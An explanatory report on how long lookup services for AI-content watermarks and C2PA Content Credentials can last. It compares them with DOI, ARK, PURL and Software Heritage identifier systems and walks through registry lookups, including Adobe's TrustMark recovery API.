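# How long lookup services for AI-content watermarks and credentials can last

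## Three ways to check a file's origin, and what each depends on

Content provenance is the history of a photograph, recording or video: who or what made it, and what people or software changed afterwards. Companies that run AI generators now mark much of their output with part of that history, either as data attached to the file or as a faint pattern in the pixels or sound. In the European Union, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, and from 2 December 2026 this duty also covers systems that were on the market before August that year (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*).

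People need software to find these marks, and in many cases an organisation also has to keep a service running to look up what they mean.

Suppose that in 2026 someone uses a commercial image generator to make a photorealistic image of a flooded railway station. The company behind the generator attaches a signed record to the file and hides a mark in the pixels. The user posts the picture to a social network, which shrinks it and discards the record. This is common. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths among the things that strip such records. Five years later the company closes. In 2036 a historian finds a copy and wants to know whether the flood happened, or at least whether the picture was AI-generated. Her chances of finding out depend on what is left in the file and on who still runs the software and databases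 needed to check it.

### The terms

An *identifier* is a name or number that stands for one object. A *resolver* is a service that takes an identifier and returns the object, its record or its current location. A *persistent identifier*, such as the DOI on a scholarly article, is one that an institution commits to keeping resolvable after the object moves or changes hands. A *registry* is a database that links identifiers, or codes that software computes from the content, to provenance records.

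The record attached to the flood picture is a *manifest*, which the public sees under the name Content Credential. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), in which more than 300 organisations and individuals take part, writes the standard for manifests. Under its *Content Credentials* specification, a manifest holds statements about the file, such as which program created it and which program cropped it, and a *signature* over those statements. The maker signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which travels with the manifest inside a certificate. One statement must contain a hash, a short code computed from the file's bytes, so that if the picture changes, the hash no longer matches. C2PA calls this a hard binding.

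A valid signature proves only that the holder of some key signed. A verifier therefore uses a *trust list*, which names the certificate issuers whose signatures it accepts. Even then, the manifest shows who vouched for the picture but not whether they did so honestly.

A *watermark* here is a set of small, imperceptible changes that an encoder makes to the pixels or sound and a matching decoder looks for. An *identifier watermark* carries a number to look up in a registry. A *presence-only watermark* has no such number and shows only that a given system made or altered the content. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) lists the capacity of Tree-Ring, an image scheme, as one bit, enough for yes or no, and that of StegaStamp as about 100 bits, enough for roughly 10^30 different numbers. Google had marked 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in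 *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, and 37 bits would be enough to give each a separate number.

A *fingerprint* is a code that software computes from a file's content without changing the file. Similar copies give similar codes, so the software can search a registry for near matches. This works on pictures that nobody marked, but a search can return the wrong picture. Kazempourradi and colleagues say a registry of millions of items can tolerate at most one false match in ten million comparisons. At that rate, a search of a million entries still returns a false match about one time in ten. C2PA calls a watermark or fingerprint a *soft binding* when it is used to find a manifest that the file has lost.

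A *detector* is software or an online service that tests whether a file carries a given watermark. Detectors, registries and resolvers are *lookup services* if an organisation has to keep them running. That organisation is the *operator*, and it can also close them.

### The three checks

The historian's copy has no manifest, but if she had a copy straight from the generator, she could verify the manifest inside it. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes the steps. The software confirms that the file contains a signed manifest, checks the signature, and checks the signer's certificate against a trust list. It then recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. Apart from the trust list, everything the check needs is in the file or in software that anyone can write, because the standard is open. The check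 therefore doesn't depend on the closed company. A signature needs a trusted time-stamp to remain valid after its certificate expires, but with one, the specification allows validation to continue indefinitely.

Suppose the hidden mark is an identifier watermark. A decoder extracts the number, and a program sends it to the registry. The registry returns the stored manifest, which then goes through the signature check. The hash no longer matches because the social network changed the file's bytes when it shrank the picture. Young and colleagues rate such a result as low confidence, since somebody may have altered more than the size. The result would still give the historian a lead to a generator, a signer and probably a date. Without the registry, she would have no way to look up the number. *C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025) says that C2PA describes how software should query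 a registry but doesn't run a central one, and that separate bodies operate registries under their own policies.

A fingerprint search needs the registry just as much, and the fingerprint algorithm besides. Young and colleagues warn that an operator who retires a weak algorithm may be unable to migrate the old database to the new one. (The operator would have to compute every code again, and for that it needs the original pictures, which a registry of manifests need not hold.)

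A presence-only watermark needs no registry. The detector looks for the pattern and reports whether it is there, as Google's public portal for its SynthID watermark does. A mark's design doesn't always determine whether it is presence-only. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a mark that can hold several bits and that Google adapts to different models and users, but the portal shows visitors only whether the mark is present and, for video and audio, in which segments.

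Whether a watermark can be read depends on who has the detector. Young and colleagues distinguish private watermarks, which only a small group such as a firm's own employees can read, from restricted ones, which licensed parties can read, and public ones, which have an open decoder. Firms have a reason to keep the decoder secret, because an attacker who can query it freely can keep altering a picture until the mark no longer registers, or work out how to forge the mark. But if the firm closes, nobody can read the mark unless someone else has the decoder and its key. The detector for a Tree-Ring mark, for example, also needs access to the image model itself (Srinivasan 2024, *Detecting AI fingerprints*), so somebody would have to preserve the whole generator.

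| What must still exist | Signed manifest in the file | Identifier watermark and registry | Presence-only watermark | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File data | The exact bytes, manifest included | A copy clean enough for the decoder | A copy clean enough for the detector | Whoever kept the copy |
| Decoder or other reading software | Any validator for the open standard | The decoder for that watermark | The detector for that watermark | For manifests, anyone; for watermarks, the owner and its licensees, or anyone if the decoder is public |
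| Secret key | None; the public key is in the manifest | Needed for many schemes | Needed for many schemes | The watermark's owner |
| Database | None | The registry, with its stored manifests | None | The registry's operator |
| Domain name | None, if the verifier has saved the trust list | The web address of the registry | The web address of the detector, if it exists only online | The operator, for as long as it renews the name |
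| Trust list | Needed | Needed to check the recovered manifest | None | C2PA, and anyone who saved a copy |

The domain name costs little to renew, but software may have the registry's address built in. If the name lapses, that software can't find even an intact database at another address until somebody redirects it.

### Durability of the mark and of the service

When engineers call a watermark durable, they usually mean that the mark survives changes to the file. Stable Signature, an image watermark listed in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, still gives better than 90% accuracy after 90% of the picture is cropped away. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested openly available watermarks against 32 routine transformations, including compression, resizing and cropping. When they tried watermarks and fingerprints on the same altered images, one or the other succeeded on 69% of the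 copies. In tests like these, the researchers run the decoder themselves and have the registry at hand. The results therefore help show what a social network does to a mark, but not whether anyone will still be running the decoder in 2036.

Both conditions have to hold, so if they are independent, which seems a fair assumption here, their probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a service has a 5% chance of closing each year. Its chance of lasting ten years is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A picture with a 69% chance of remaining recognisable therefore has about a 41% chance of getting an answer after ten years. An indestructible mark would raise that only to about 60%.

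Saving a copy of the decoder helps, but its results may depend on the hardware it runs on. In the same benchmark, watermark bits changed between x86 and ARM computers, two common processor families, because the machines converted colours differently. Anyone running an old decoder on 2036 hardware would want to test it on a few images with known watermarks before trusting its results.

In January 2024, Srinivasan urged policymakers to decide who takes over a developer's detection service if the developer dissolves, since the content it generated will keep circulating.

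### What a missing answer means

The historian tries every detector she can find, and none reports a mark. The picture may never have carried one, because it came from a camera or from a generator whose maker adds no marks. Even when a maker does mark its output, the result can be unclear, and Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* lists very simple content and very small edits as common reasons. The picture may also have had a mark that heavy editing removed. Rijo reports that the FAQ of Google's portal says this can happen and that a negative result does not rule out AI.

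She may also have used the wrong detector. When Srinivasan wrote, each developer's detector could read only that developer's mark, so people had to try detectors one by one and could never be sure they had tried them all. Sharing detectors between companies has made this a little easier. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google's portal now covers marks from four companies, with Apple to follow as the fifth. But closing a shared portal can remove the public check on several companies' marks at once.

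The right detector may also have shut down in 2031. That should be easy to notice because its page won't load, but a tool that combines several checks can hide the failure. The verification page described in OpenAI's *Provenance signals in content processed by OpenAI tools*, for example, looks for both a SynthID watermark and a trusted manifest. If one check in such a tool stopped working and the page reported only that it had found nothing, the user couldn't tell that the check had failed.

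Young and colleagues tabulated 60 combinations of results that software can get when it checks a file for a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint in turn. In 16 of them the file contains a manifest whose hash matches, and all 16 validate, including the one where neither the watermark service nor the fingerprint service is accessible. In 22 the file has no manifest, like the flood picture. Only two of those end in a firm match, and both require a readable watermark, a stored manifest and an exact copy. Twelve end as "indeterminate", including both the case where the software looked for a watermark and a fingerprint and found neither, and the case where it could not access either service. Where a manifest is missing from the registry, the table often lists a timeout as the likely cause, which is sensible in 2026, but it does not list permanent closure.

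Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the error-correcting detectors of TrustMark, an openly available watermark, reported a mark in 5.9 to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the variant. If a program sends the number from one of these false positives to a registry, it will most likely get nothing back, just as it would if the registry had lost the entry.

If we take the benchmark's 69% detection rate at face value, the service, while it runs, returns no result for about 31 in 100 marked pictures and for nearly all unmarked ones. Getting no result should therefore cut the odds that a picture came from the company's generator to about a third of what they were. After the service closes, no picture gets a result, marked or unmarked, so a historian's failed lookup should not change the odds.

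## How persistent identifier systems keep names working

Failed lookups are an old problem for libraries and academic publishers. Scholars began citing web pages in the 1990s, and the pages moved or disappeared. In February 2005, Frank McCown and colleagues tested 4,387 web addresses from ten years of articles in *D-Lib Magazine* and found that about 30% failed (International DOI Foundation, *DOI News*, 2005). They estimated the half-life of an address at about ten years.

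Publishers and libraries responded by citing names instead of addresses. An organisation keeps a table that matches each name to a current address and runs a web server that redirects readers there. Kunze and Winston (2026), in *Archival Resource Key (ARK) persistent identifiers*, point out that all these schemes use the same redirect as commercial link shorteners. The schemes differ in who has promised to maintain the table and what happens if that organisation stops.

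### A DOI lookup, step by step

The usual name for a journal article is a Digital Object Identifier (DOI). In *On the Persistence of Persistent Identifiers of the Scholarly Web*, Klein and Balakireva (2020) followed the DOI 10.1007/978-3-030-30760-8_15, which belongs to a book chapter published by Springer. The prefix before the slash marks the DOI as Springer's, and Springer chose the rest.

A reader who clicks on the DOI reaches the proxy, a free web server at doi.org that the non-profit DOI Foundation maintains. The proxy uses the Handle System, general-purpose software for storing records under permanent names. The lookup then goes through the stages below, according to the Foundation's *DOI Proxy Resolution Function*.

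| Step | Who controls it | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The browser sends the DOI to the proxy | DOI Foundation | Loss of the doi.org domain, or an outage |
| The proxy asks a global registry which local handle service holds the record | The Handle System's operators | An outage of the shared servers |
| The local service returns the record, with the stored address | DOI Foundation or a registration agency | Loss of the database |
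| The proxy redirects the browser to the stored address | DOI Foundation, using an address from the publisher | An address that nobody has updated |
| The publisher's server shows the page | The publisher | A closed site, a lapsed domain or a server that turns the visitor away |

In the Springer example, doi.org made the first redirect and Springer's own servers made two more before the page appeared. The DOI system has no control over the last two. If Springer rebuilt its website without reporting the new addresses, doi.org would keep sending readers to a page that no longer exists.

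The steps that the system controls can also fail. On 17 March 2026 a surge of traffic destabilised several handle servers, and for about three hours readers could not resolve DOIs registered through Crossref, an agency that serves publishers. Crossref's *DOI resolution and deposit outage on 17 March 2026* (2026) adds that all the registration agencies rely on the Handle System. No records were lost, and Crossref later reprocessed the failed registrations. Four months earlier, network trouble at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had made many DOI links slow or unusable. The notices in Crossref's *Cloudflare network problems affecting DOI.org resolution* (2025) run from 12:51 to 20:01 UTC.

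It isn't entirely clear who governs the Handle System. According to Crossref's account of the March outage, the DOI Foundation governs it and the Corporation for National Research Initiatives, which developed it in the early 1990s, operates it. The DOI Foundation's *Persistence as a Design Feature of the DOI System* says the DONA Foundation governs it. Perhaps Crossref means the servers that hold DOIs and the DOI Foundation means the whole system.

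### The duty to keep addresses current

Publishers register DOIs through one of the DOI Foundation's 12 registration agencies. Crossref's *Persistent identifiers in research infrastructure policy* (2026) reports that Crossref, a non-profit membership organisation, accounts for the vast majority of DOI use. The Foundation's *Registrant Roles and Duties* makes registrants at every agency responsible for maintaining their DOIs' addresses and data, and Crossref's contract specifies these duties.

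In its membership terms, Crossref (2025) requires each member to keep every DOI it registers leading to a working page that describes the item or links to it. The member must keep the page's address up to date and promptly correct any errors that Crossref reports. If it withdraws an article, it must post a notice and update the record. It must also use its best efforts to sign up with an outside archive that would make the content available if the member stopped hosting it. The duties to maintain addresses and arrange an archive continue after membership ends.

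Complying takes little work, because a publisher that moves to a new website can upload a plain list of DOIs and new addresses, in batches of up to 3,000, as Crossref's *Updating your metadata* explains. Crossref reports that members have made at least one update to close to 70% of the records registered over the past decade, though this counts any change, such as a corrected author's name, not only new addresses.

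Crossref's main sanction against a negligent member is to end its membership, which stops it from registering new DOIs. This is a strong deterrent for publishers that are still bringing out new issues, but it hardly affects those that are closing down, whose addresses are the most likely to break.

Readers have no rights under the terms. Crossref promises only "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep its service available, accepts no liability for lost data, and can change the terms on 60 days' notice. (Crossref planned to publish new standards for members in December 2026, according to a notice on its *DOI crawler report* page.) With such a modest legal promise, the system seems to work mainly because publishers want readers to reach their articles, and updating the table is the easiest way to make sure they do.

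### What pays for the lookups

In 2026, Crossref charges $1 to register a current journal article and nothing for later changes to its record. Members also pay an annual fee, which Crossref lowered in January from $275 to $200 for the smallest publishers (Crossref, 2026). The one-time registration fees bring in about 60% of its revenue. According to Crossref's *Fee update*, most of the $1 charges will fall to 95 cents in January 2027.

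Crossref's fees for this year's articles help maintain its records of articles from 2005. That works as long as scholars keep publishing. If new registrations stopped, Crossref would lose more than half its income and still have hundreds of millions of records to look after. Its operating reserve would cover one year's expenses. It is less exposed to the loss of any one publisher, since over a third of its revenue comes from organisations in the smallest membership tier.

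At least one other agency, DataCite, whose members register DOIs mainly for research data, is moving away from charging by volume. It says a fee tied closely to the number of DOIs no longer reflects what participation means (DataCite, 2026).

Redirects cost very little. The DOI Foundation's *Sustainability* page gives its budget as around $1 million a year, all from agencies and other members, with about 70% spent on infrastructure. Its *About Us* page lists more than 3 billion lookups a month, so the budget works out at less than $30 per million lookups. That figure excludes what agencies and publishers spend on their own records and websites, which must be far more.

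The organisations that fund these identifier systems also govern them. The DOI Foundation's elected, unpaid board consists of registration agencies and members, according to its *Board & Governance* page. Crossref's board also comes from its membership. Universities, university presses and libraries held six of the 16 seats on the board due to start in 2025, according to Crossref's *2024 POSI audit* (2024). Crossref is also setting up an association in Belgium so that one country's laws or politics can't bring down the whole system.

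### When a publisher or an agency disappears

A DOI keeps pointing to the last address on record, whatever happens to the member that registered it. Crossref promises this for "the year 2100 and beyond" in *What happens to my DOIs if my membership is suspended/revoked* (2025). A former member can still have Crossref's support team change its addresses, even if it owes fees.

A publisher that is about to close can transfer its DOIs to another publisher. If it has a contract with an archive such as Portico or CLOCKSS, Crossref can point the DOIs to the archive's copies. Crossref also helped one member without such a contract save its pages in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, and the DOIs now lead to those copies.

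Someone at the publisher has to arrange all of this before the staff leave. If nobody does, the membership terms let Crossref redirect the DOIs to an archive or to its own "Defunct DOI" page. Even from that page, readers can learn that the DOI was real and that the content is no longer at its old address. The historian with the flood picture had no such information when her lookup returned nothing.

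Agencies can also fail. The DOI Foundation (then the International DOI Foundation) set rules for this in its *IDF RA suspension and termination procedures* (2005). A suspended agency can still edit its DOIs but can't delete them, and a terminated agency can do neither. If an agency runs its own handle service, the Foundation keeps copies of its records in a central directory and redirects lookups to them when it terminates the agency. Another agency then takes over or manages the DOIs, or the Foundation answers lookups with a fixed message, for example that the DOI is no longer active. The former agency is supposed to pay for managing any DOIs it hasn't transferred, but a bankrupt agency probably couldn't.

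In November 2005 the Foundation announced that R.R. Bowker, an existing agency, would take over the DOIs that Content Directions had assigned, and that The Stationery Office was transferring its role as an agency to Nielsen BookData. A third agency, Learning Objects Network, withdrew and planned to get DOIs for its customers through another agency. In each case the replacement was a company already in the same business. A registry with no close competitors might find it harder to get another organization to take over its records.

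Agencies now agree in advance to the terms in the DOI Foundation's *RA Agreement* for passing their names to a successor. But the Foundation guarantees only the basic lookup. If an agency closes, the Foundation will make "best efforts" to keep its additional services going, but warns that these may depend on data or procedures the Foundation doesn't have. A search engine built on a table of names and addresses is harder to hand over than the table itself.

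The Foundation has also planned for its own closure. It has agreements to transfer the system to other parties, and because the DOI is an international standard, another organisation could take over as its registration authority. If the technical operator closed, the data and licences would revert to the Foundation. These arrangements are untested because both organisations are still running.

### ARKs, and the claim that persistence is a "matter of service"

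The often-quoted remark that persistence is "purely a matter of service" comes from the specification of the Archival Resource Key (ARK), a scheme that dates from 2001. The phrase appears as a "founding principle" in draft 01, by Kunze, and was still there in draft 43, *The ARK Identifier Scheme*, issued in May 2026 (Kunze and Bermès, 2026).

Kunze and Bermès define an identifier as an association between a string of characters and an object, so it exists only while somebody keeps a record of the association. They argue that redirecting from a name to an address is an old technique that any web server can perform, and that maintaining the table of redirects costs the same under any scheme. The threats to a name over decades are a loss of funding, political trouble and the lack of a successor, none of which syntax can affect. A scheme can even make persistence harder if every lookup depends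 on special-purpose software that someone has to maintain. They conclude that persistence is difficult, "not known to be commercially attractive", and likely to interest only the few providers whose mission includes preservation.

This argument is mostly convincing, but the choice of scheme can still matter because some schemes include obligations to an institution. A publisher that chooses a Crossref DOI signs a contract with duties that continue after its membership ends, while a library that assigns an ARK signs no such contract. Kunze and Bermès could fairly reply that the contract is itself part of the service.

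ARKs make it easier to change the server. The British Library's identifier for the Lindisfarne Gospels, a medieval manuscript, is ark:81055/man_10000006.0x000002. The number 81055 stands for the library, and the part after the slash is the name the library gave the manuscript. An ARK becomes a link when a resolver's address is put in front of it. If that resolver closes, a reader can use another resolver's address, and the ARK still refers to the same object. One public resolver, N2T, finds the institution by looking up its number in a registry, a plain text file that anyone can copy.

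An ARK provider can also state its own commitments. Adding "?info" to an ARK should return this statement and a description of the object. A provider might commit to keeping the description permanently but the object only for a limited time. Kunze and Bermès want readers to judge the promise by the current provider's track record, since the intentions of whoever first assigned the name hardly matter after enough time. The quality of these statements varies. Kunze and Winston's example of an "?info" response is a University of Pennsylvania Libraries record of a Philadelphia theatre item from 1869, and its persistence field contains only a code for "unavailable". They chose this single record to illustrate something else, but no contract obliges a provider to fill in the field.

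Kunze and Winston count more than 15.3 billion ARKs from over 1,700 institutions, which pay no fees. About 15 billion of these are for genealogical records at one organisation, FamilySearch, so the total is a poor measure of how widely institutions use ARKs. The list of institutions is more informative, and includes 13 national libraries, 254 archives and 144 museums, most of which would keep their collections even without ARKs.

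### PURLs and a change of operator

The Persistent Uniform Resource Locator (PURL) is even simpler. A PURL is an ordinary web address at purl.org, and its owner logs in to change where it leads. OCLC, a library cooperative based in Ohio, started the service in 1995.

In September 2016, after about a year of joint work, OCLC handed the PURL service to the Internet Archive, the non-profit library that runs the Wayback Machine. The Internet Archive took over the existing table and began running the purl.org address, and owners could still edit their entries. Nobody had to change the PURLs they had put in documents over the previous two decades. OCLC was in good health and had a year to prepare, whereas a failing company wouldn't have that much time.

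Links can still fail when the resolver works. In McCown and colleagues' 2005 sample, all the DOIs and bare Handle identifiers resolved, but only 57% of the PURLs did, even though OCLC was running the PURL service normally. The sample included only a small number of each, and the summary comes from the DOI Foundation's own newsletter. Still, this difference would be expected if Crossref's members had a duty to update their addresses and PURL owners did not.

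### What the studies of failure measured

Klein and Balakireva drew 10,000 DOIs at random from 93 million that the Internet Archive had crawled, and requested each in four ways. One request asked only for the page's technical header. A second asked for the whole page with a simple command-line program, a third did the same with some settings that imitate a browser, and the fourth used a real Chrome browser under software control. They ran all four from a rented Amazon server and again from inside Los Alamos National Laboratory, where they worked and which subscribes to some of the journals. Their study is easy to misread as showing that half of all DOIs are broken.

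All four requests succeeded for 48.3% of the DOIs when sent from the Amazon server and for 66.9% when sent from the laboratory. Chrome did much better than the simple program. It got successful responses for 87.8% of the DOIs when run from the Amazon server and 90.2% when run from the laboratory, and for 99% of those that led to content the laboratory subscribed to.

A request for a missing article would fail for people and programs alike, so most of these failures must come from publishers' servers that treat software differently from people. Popular websites were no more consistent. When Klein and Balakireva ran the same four tests on 10,000 popular web addresses, 53.6% passed all four. These results show that a lookup can work for a person and fail for a program, which matters for any service that other software is meant to query. However, they are six years old and can't show whether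 a successful response contained the right article.

In *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion*, Macgregor and Davidson (2025) studied the repositories where universities and other bodies keep papers and data. They compiled a list of 3,751 European repositories from two current directories and a 2006 snapshot of an older one. In June 2025 they tested each repository's home address and the machine interface through which other programs collect its records. They found that 824 home addresses (22%) and 1,643 machine interfaces (44%) were dead. For 751 of the 824 dead home addresses, the domain name itself no longer existed.

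Some of the content was still online, in repositories that had reopened at a new address with different software. Macgregor and Davidson call these "zombies" because the old links break just as they would if the repository had closed. In 148 cases, the home page redirected visitors to a new location but the machine interface no longer worked. The same failure would affect most queries to a registry of provenance records, because they would come from programs.

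Macgregor and Davidson also searched the scholarly literature and found 12,040 works that refer to content in dead repositories. Of the 10,375 works with reliable dates, 2,801 cited a repository that was already dead when the work was published, which is 27%, although the paper gives 37%.

They calculate that 1.07% of repositories shut down each year. That is probably too low, because the formula treats all 3,751 repositories as if they had been running for the full 23 years, and launches worldwide did not peak until 2012, by one directory's count. If the average repository had been running for 12 years, the same number of closures would imply a rate of about 2% a year, and about 82% of repositories would still be running after a decade.

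The study measured the survival of repositories, which no identifier scheme controls, rather than of DOIs. A DOI for a paper in a dead repository still resolves to its last address, and someone could still point it to a new copy.

### Identifiers that anyone can recompute

All the schemes so far need a table. A content-derived identifier does without one, because anyone who has the object can compute its name.

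Software Heritage, a source code archive that the French research institute Inria launched in 2016, computes each file's identifier from its contents. Its software puts a header before the file's bytes, made up of the word "blob", the file's length and a zero byte. It then runs the result through SHA-1, a hash function that turns any input into 40 hexadecimal digits, and adds a label. The text of version 3 of the GNU General Public License, a common software licence, always gets the identifier swh:1:cnt:94a9ed024d3859793618152ea559a168bbcbb5e2. For a folder, the software hashes a list of the names and identifiers of everything inside, so a single identifier can identify the exact contents of a whole project. Changing one character in a file changes the identifiers of that file and every folder above it. The scheme became an international standard, ISO/IEC 18670, in 2025.

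Nobody assigns these identifiers, so they don't depend on anyone's fees or domain names. Someone who finds a file on an old disk can compute its identifier offline and compare it with the one in a published paper. If the two identifiers match, the file is the right one, even if Software Heritage has closed.

A person who has only the identifier can't reconstruct the file from it. She needs someone who has kept a copy and lets people search for it. Software Heritage also does this, and that part of its work needs disks, staff and a budget, like any other archive's. Code from Google Code and Gitorious, two hosting sites that shut down in the mid-2010s, is still available because Software Heritage copied it in time.

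Hash functions also become less secure over time. In 2017 researchers produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Those files get different Software Heritage identifiers because a header is added to each file before hashing, but an attacker with enough computing power could create two files that still match with the header included. The "1" in "swh:1" is a version number, so a later version could use a stronger function.

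A more immediate problem for images is that shrinking one changes its identifier, just as it breaks the match with a manifest's hash. The International Standard Content Code (ISCC) is an attempt to solve this with fingerprints.

Content-derived identifiers are therefore a partial exception to the claim that persistence is purely a matter of service. When a name is derived from an object's content, anyone who has the object can confirm that the name refers to it without using a service, but finding a copy still requires one.

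### Four conditions for a lasting lookup

Persistent identifiers are only about thirty years old, and most of the schemes that people still write about are ones that survived. Any lessons from them are therefore tentative, but four conditions seem to matter.

Keeping the lookups working should be part of the operator's mandate, as it is for the DOI Foundation and the national libraries that assign ARKs. But a mandate isn't enough. Of the 824 dead repositories, 620 belonged to universities and similar institutions, and many repositories of this kind are run by libraries, whose job is to preserve material.

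Lack of funding is one likely reason repositories died, though Macgregor and Davidson couldn't establish why particular ones did. They cite work that found repositories relying on funding periods as short as two to five years. An operator needs recurring income, preferably from people who would notice if lookups failed, and preferably income that would continue if new registrations stopped. Crossref meets the first preference better than the second.

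Someone must also be responsible for updating the table and have a reason to do it. An active publisher has a reason because it has another issue to publish next month. The responsibility is weakest just after an organisation closes or moves, when its addresses are most likely to be changing.

The last condition is a successor that has the right to take over and a copy of what it needs to do so. An operator has to arrange this before it fails. The Foundation could keep a terminated agency's DOIs working because it already held copies of the records, and Crossref can redirect the DOIs of a publisher that no longer exists because the publisher agreed to this when it joined.

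## Recovering a stripped credential through a registry

A number hidden in a picture is harder to use than a DOI in a footnote, which a reader can recognize and look up through the DOI proxy. The historian with the flood picture can't see the number, doesn't know whose software put it there, and has no single address to send it to. C2PA has written rules for using such a mark to recover the lost manifest. It also publishes a list of the watermarks and fingerprints that companies offer for this purpose.

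### From the mark to the manifest

The rules take the form of an API, a set of requests that one program can send to another. C2PA illustrates them with a case much like the historian's. A designer uses an AI tool to draw a flood destroying a famous monument. The tool attaches a manifest, and the designer adds a watermark. Somebody else posts a screenshot of the picture as news. The screenshot has no manifest, but a reader's browser finds the watermark, fetches the manifest and labels the picture as AI-generated. The browser does this in six steps.

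1. It reads the mark, by running a watermark decoder on the pixels or computing a fingerprint. It can also upload the whole picture and leave this work to the operator.
2. It identifies the algorithm. A manifest names the algorithm behind its watermark, but the manifest is exactly what the browser lacks, so it has to try the decoders it has until one of them finds something.
3. It finds a resolver. C2PA's list may give an address, or the user may have set up the browser in advance to ask well-known registries, such as those of large news organisations.
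4. It sends the resolver the number and the algorithm's name. The resolver returns the identifiers of any matching manifests, up to ten unless the browser asks for more.
5. It sends back one of these identifiers and receives the manifest.
6. It compares the manifest with the picture.

The manifest identifier in the fourth step is less useful than a DOI, whose prefix leads to whoever holds the record, because it doesn't include the registry. Under version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, the identifier contains a long random number, optionally followed by the name of the software that made the manifest. Someone who has only the identifier must guess the registry from the software's name, if it is included.

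The comparison in the last step fails for any picture that a social network has shrunk, because the hash in the manifest no longer matches. C2PA acknowledges that a validator can't tell whether somebody changed the picture or the lookup returned the wrong manifest, so the validator must reject the manifest. A program may still display the manifest's contents, but only with warnings that the manifest is not valid and that users should not attribute its contents to the signer. Read strictly, these rules would require the browser in C2PA's own example to put such warnings next to its "AI-generated" label.

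C2PA suggests a second comparison that copes better with shrinking. The maker stores a fingerprint of the picture inside the manifest, and the browser compares it with a fingerprint of the copy it has. C2PA proposes this mainly to catch people who lift a watermark from one picture and put it on another, but it would also show the historian whether she had the right manifest. (She would still have to check its signature.)

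The API's biggest weakness is that it doesn't distinguish a record that has disappeared from one that never existed. A search without a match counts as a success and returns an empty list. A request for a manifest that the registry doesn't hold returns "not found", whether the operator deleted it, lost it or never had it. Web servers have a standard code, 410, for something that used to exist and is permanently gone, but C2PA doesn't include it among the API's responses. When a file gives a web address for its manifest, the specification uses the same error code whether the manifest is gone or temporarily unreachable. None of these responses indicates that a record once existed and is permanently gone, as Crossref's "Defunct DOI" page does.

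### Adobe's worked example

Adobe runs one of these registries, called Content Credentials cloud. Adobe's developer guide, *CAI Soft binding resolution API*, explains how to recover the manifest of a picture marked with TrustMark, a watermark the company developed.

First, a short program runs the TrustMark decoder with model variant P and a particular error-correction setting. In Adobe's example, the decoder returns a string of 68 ones and zeros. The program puts "2*" in front of the string and re-encodes it as text. It then uploads the picture to Adobe's matching service, along with the encoded string as a "hint", the name of the fingerprint that Adobe's server should use, and an API key, a code that identifies the program to Adobe. The service returns a manifest identifier and the address of a second Adobe server, which supplies the manifest. Users can also open the manifest in Inspect,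 the web viewer on Adobe's Content Authenticity site.

| What the lookup needs | Who can provide it | What the user gets without it |
|---|---|---|
| TrustMark decoder, variant P | Anyone with a copy | No number, though Adobe can still search by fingerprint |
| The settings and the "2*" prefix | Anyone with a copy of the guide | A number in a form that the service may not recognise |
| API key | Adobe | A refusal, even if the records are intact |
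| Matching service | Adobe | An error or a timeout, and a number with nowhere to go |
| Manifest server | Adobe | A manifest identifier and a dead address |
| Inspect | Adobe, or the maker of another C2PA viewer | A manifest file that another program can display |

The decoder is the easiest part to preserve, because Adobe has released TrustMark as open-source software under the MIT licence and anyone can copy and run it. Turning the decoded number into a record takes three parts that only Adobe can provide, and these could fail at different times. For example, Adobe could stop issuing keys to outsiders years before it closed the registry, and an outside archive would lose access as completely as if the registry had closed.

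Even without a registry, a decoder can show that two copies carry the same number and so probably come from the same marked original. If one copy still has its manifest, that manifest can identify the other, because a C2PA soft binding statement records the watermark's value as well as the algorithm's name (see the format definition in Google's provenance code). An archive that kept enough files with intact manifests could use them to build its own small registry, which would cover only what the archive had collected but wouldn't need anything from Adobe.

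### What "durable" promises

Adobe and its partners call credentials of this kind "durable". The Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe founded to promote the technology, describes them in *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials*. The pillars are signed metadata, a watermark that remains when a platform strips the metadata, and a fingerprint that exposes a watermark copied from another picture. The Initiative says the combination creates "permanent provenance that follows an image wherever it goes".

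This account explains how a credential can survive being stripped from a file, but it assumes the registry will stay available. C2PA is more careful and defines a durable Content Credential as one with at least one soft binding that makes it possible to find the credential in a manifest repository (its term for a registry). By that definition, a credential stops being durable when its only registry closes, even if the watermark is still readable.

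Adobe's *Use Content Credentials* says users can recover watermarked credentials "anytime" with Inspect. Another Adobe help page, last updated in September 2025, says the fingerprint and stored thumbnail ensure recovery even from a screenshot. Neither page gives a retention period or explains what would happen to the records if Adobe ended the service. These are help pages rather than contracts, and their wording was probably meant to address metadata stripping, but a photographer could reasonably take "anytime" to mean that recovery will still work in 2036.

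A record can also disappear because its owner deletes it, even when the operator is running normally. In December 2025 a photographer who had uploaded photos by accident asked on Adobe's forum, *How can I remove my work from the Content Credentials cloud?* (2025), because anyone could now see the original RAW photo. Rikk Flohr, a community manager, replied that Adobe had a back-end method for removal and would soon offer a self-service one. The self-service method was available by 19 February 2026.

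Users can now find, view and delete the credentials they have stored. Adobe says deletion removes a credential from its cloud and from Inspect's search results for possible matches. Deletion doesn't affect copies inside files or other works that used the picture as an ingredient, so part of the history may survive there. Users cannot delete credentials that disclose the use of generative AI.

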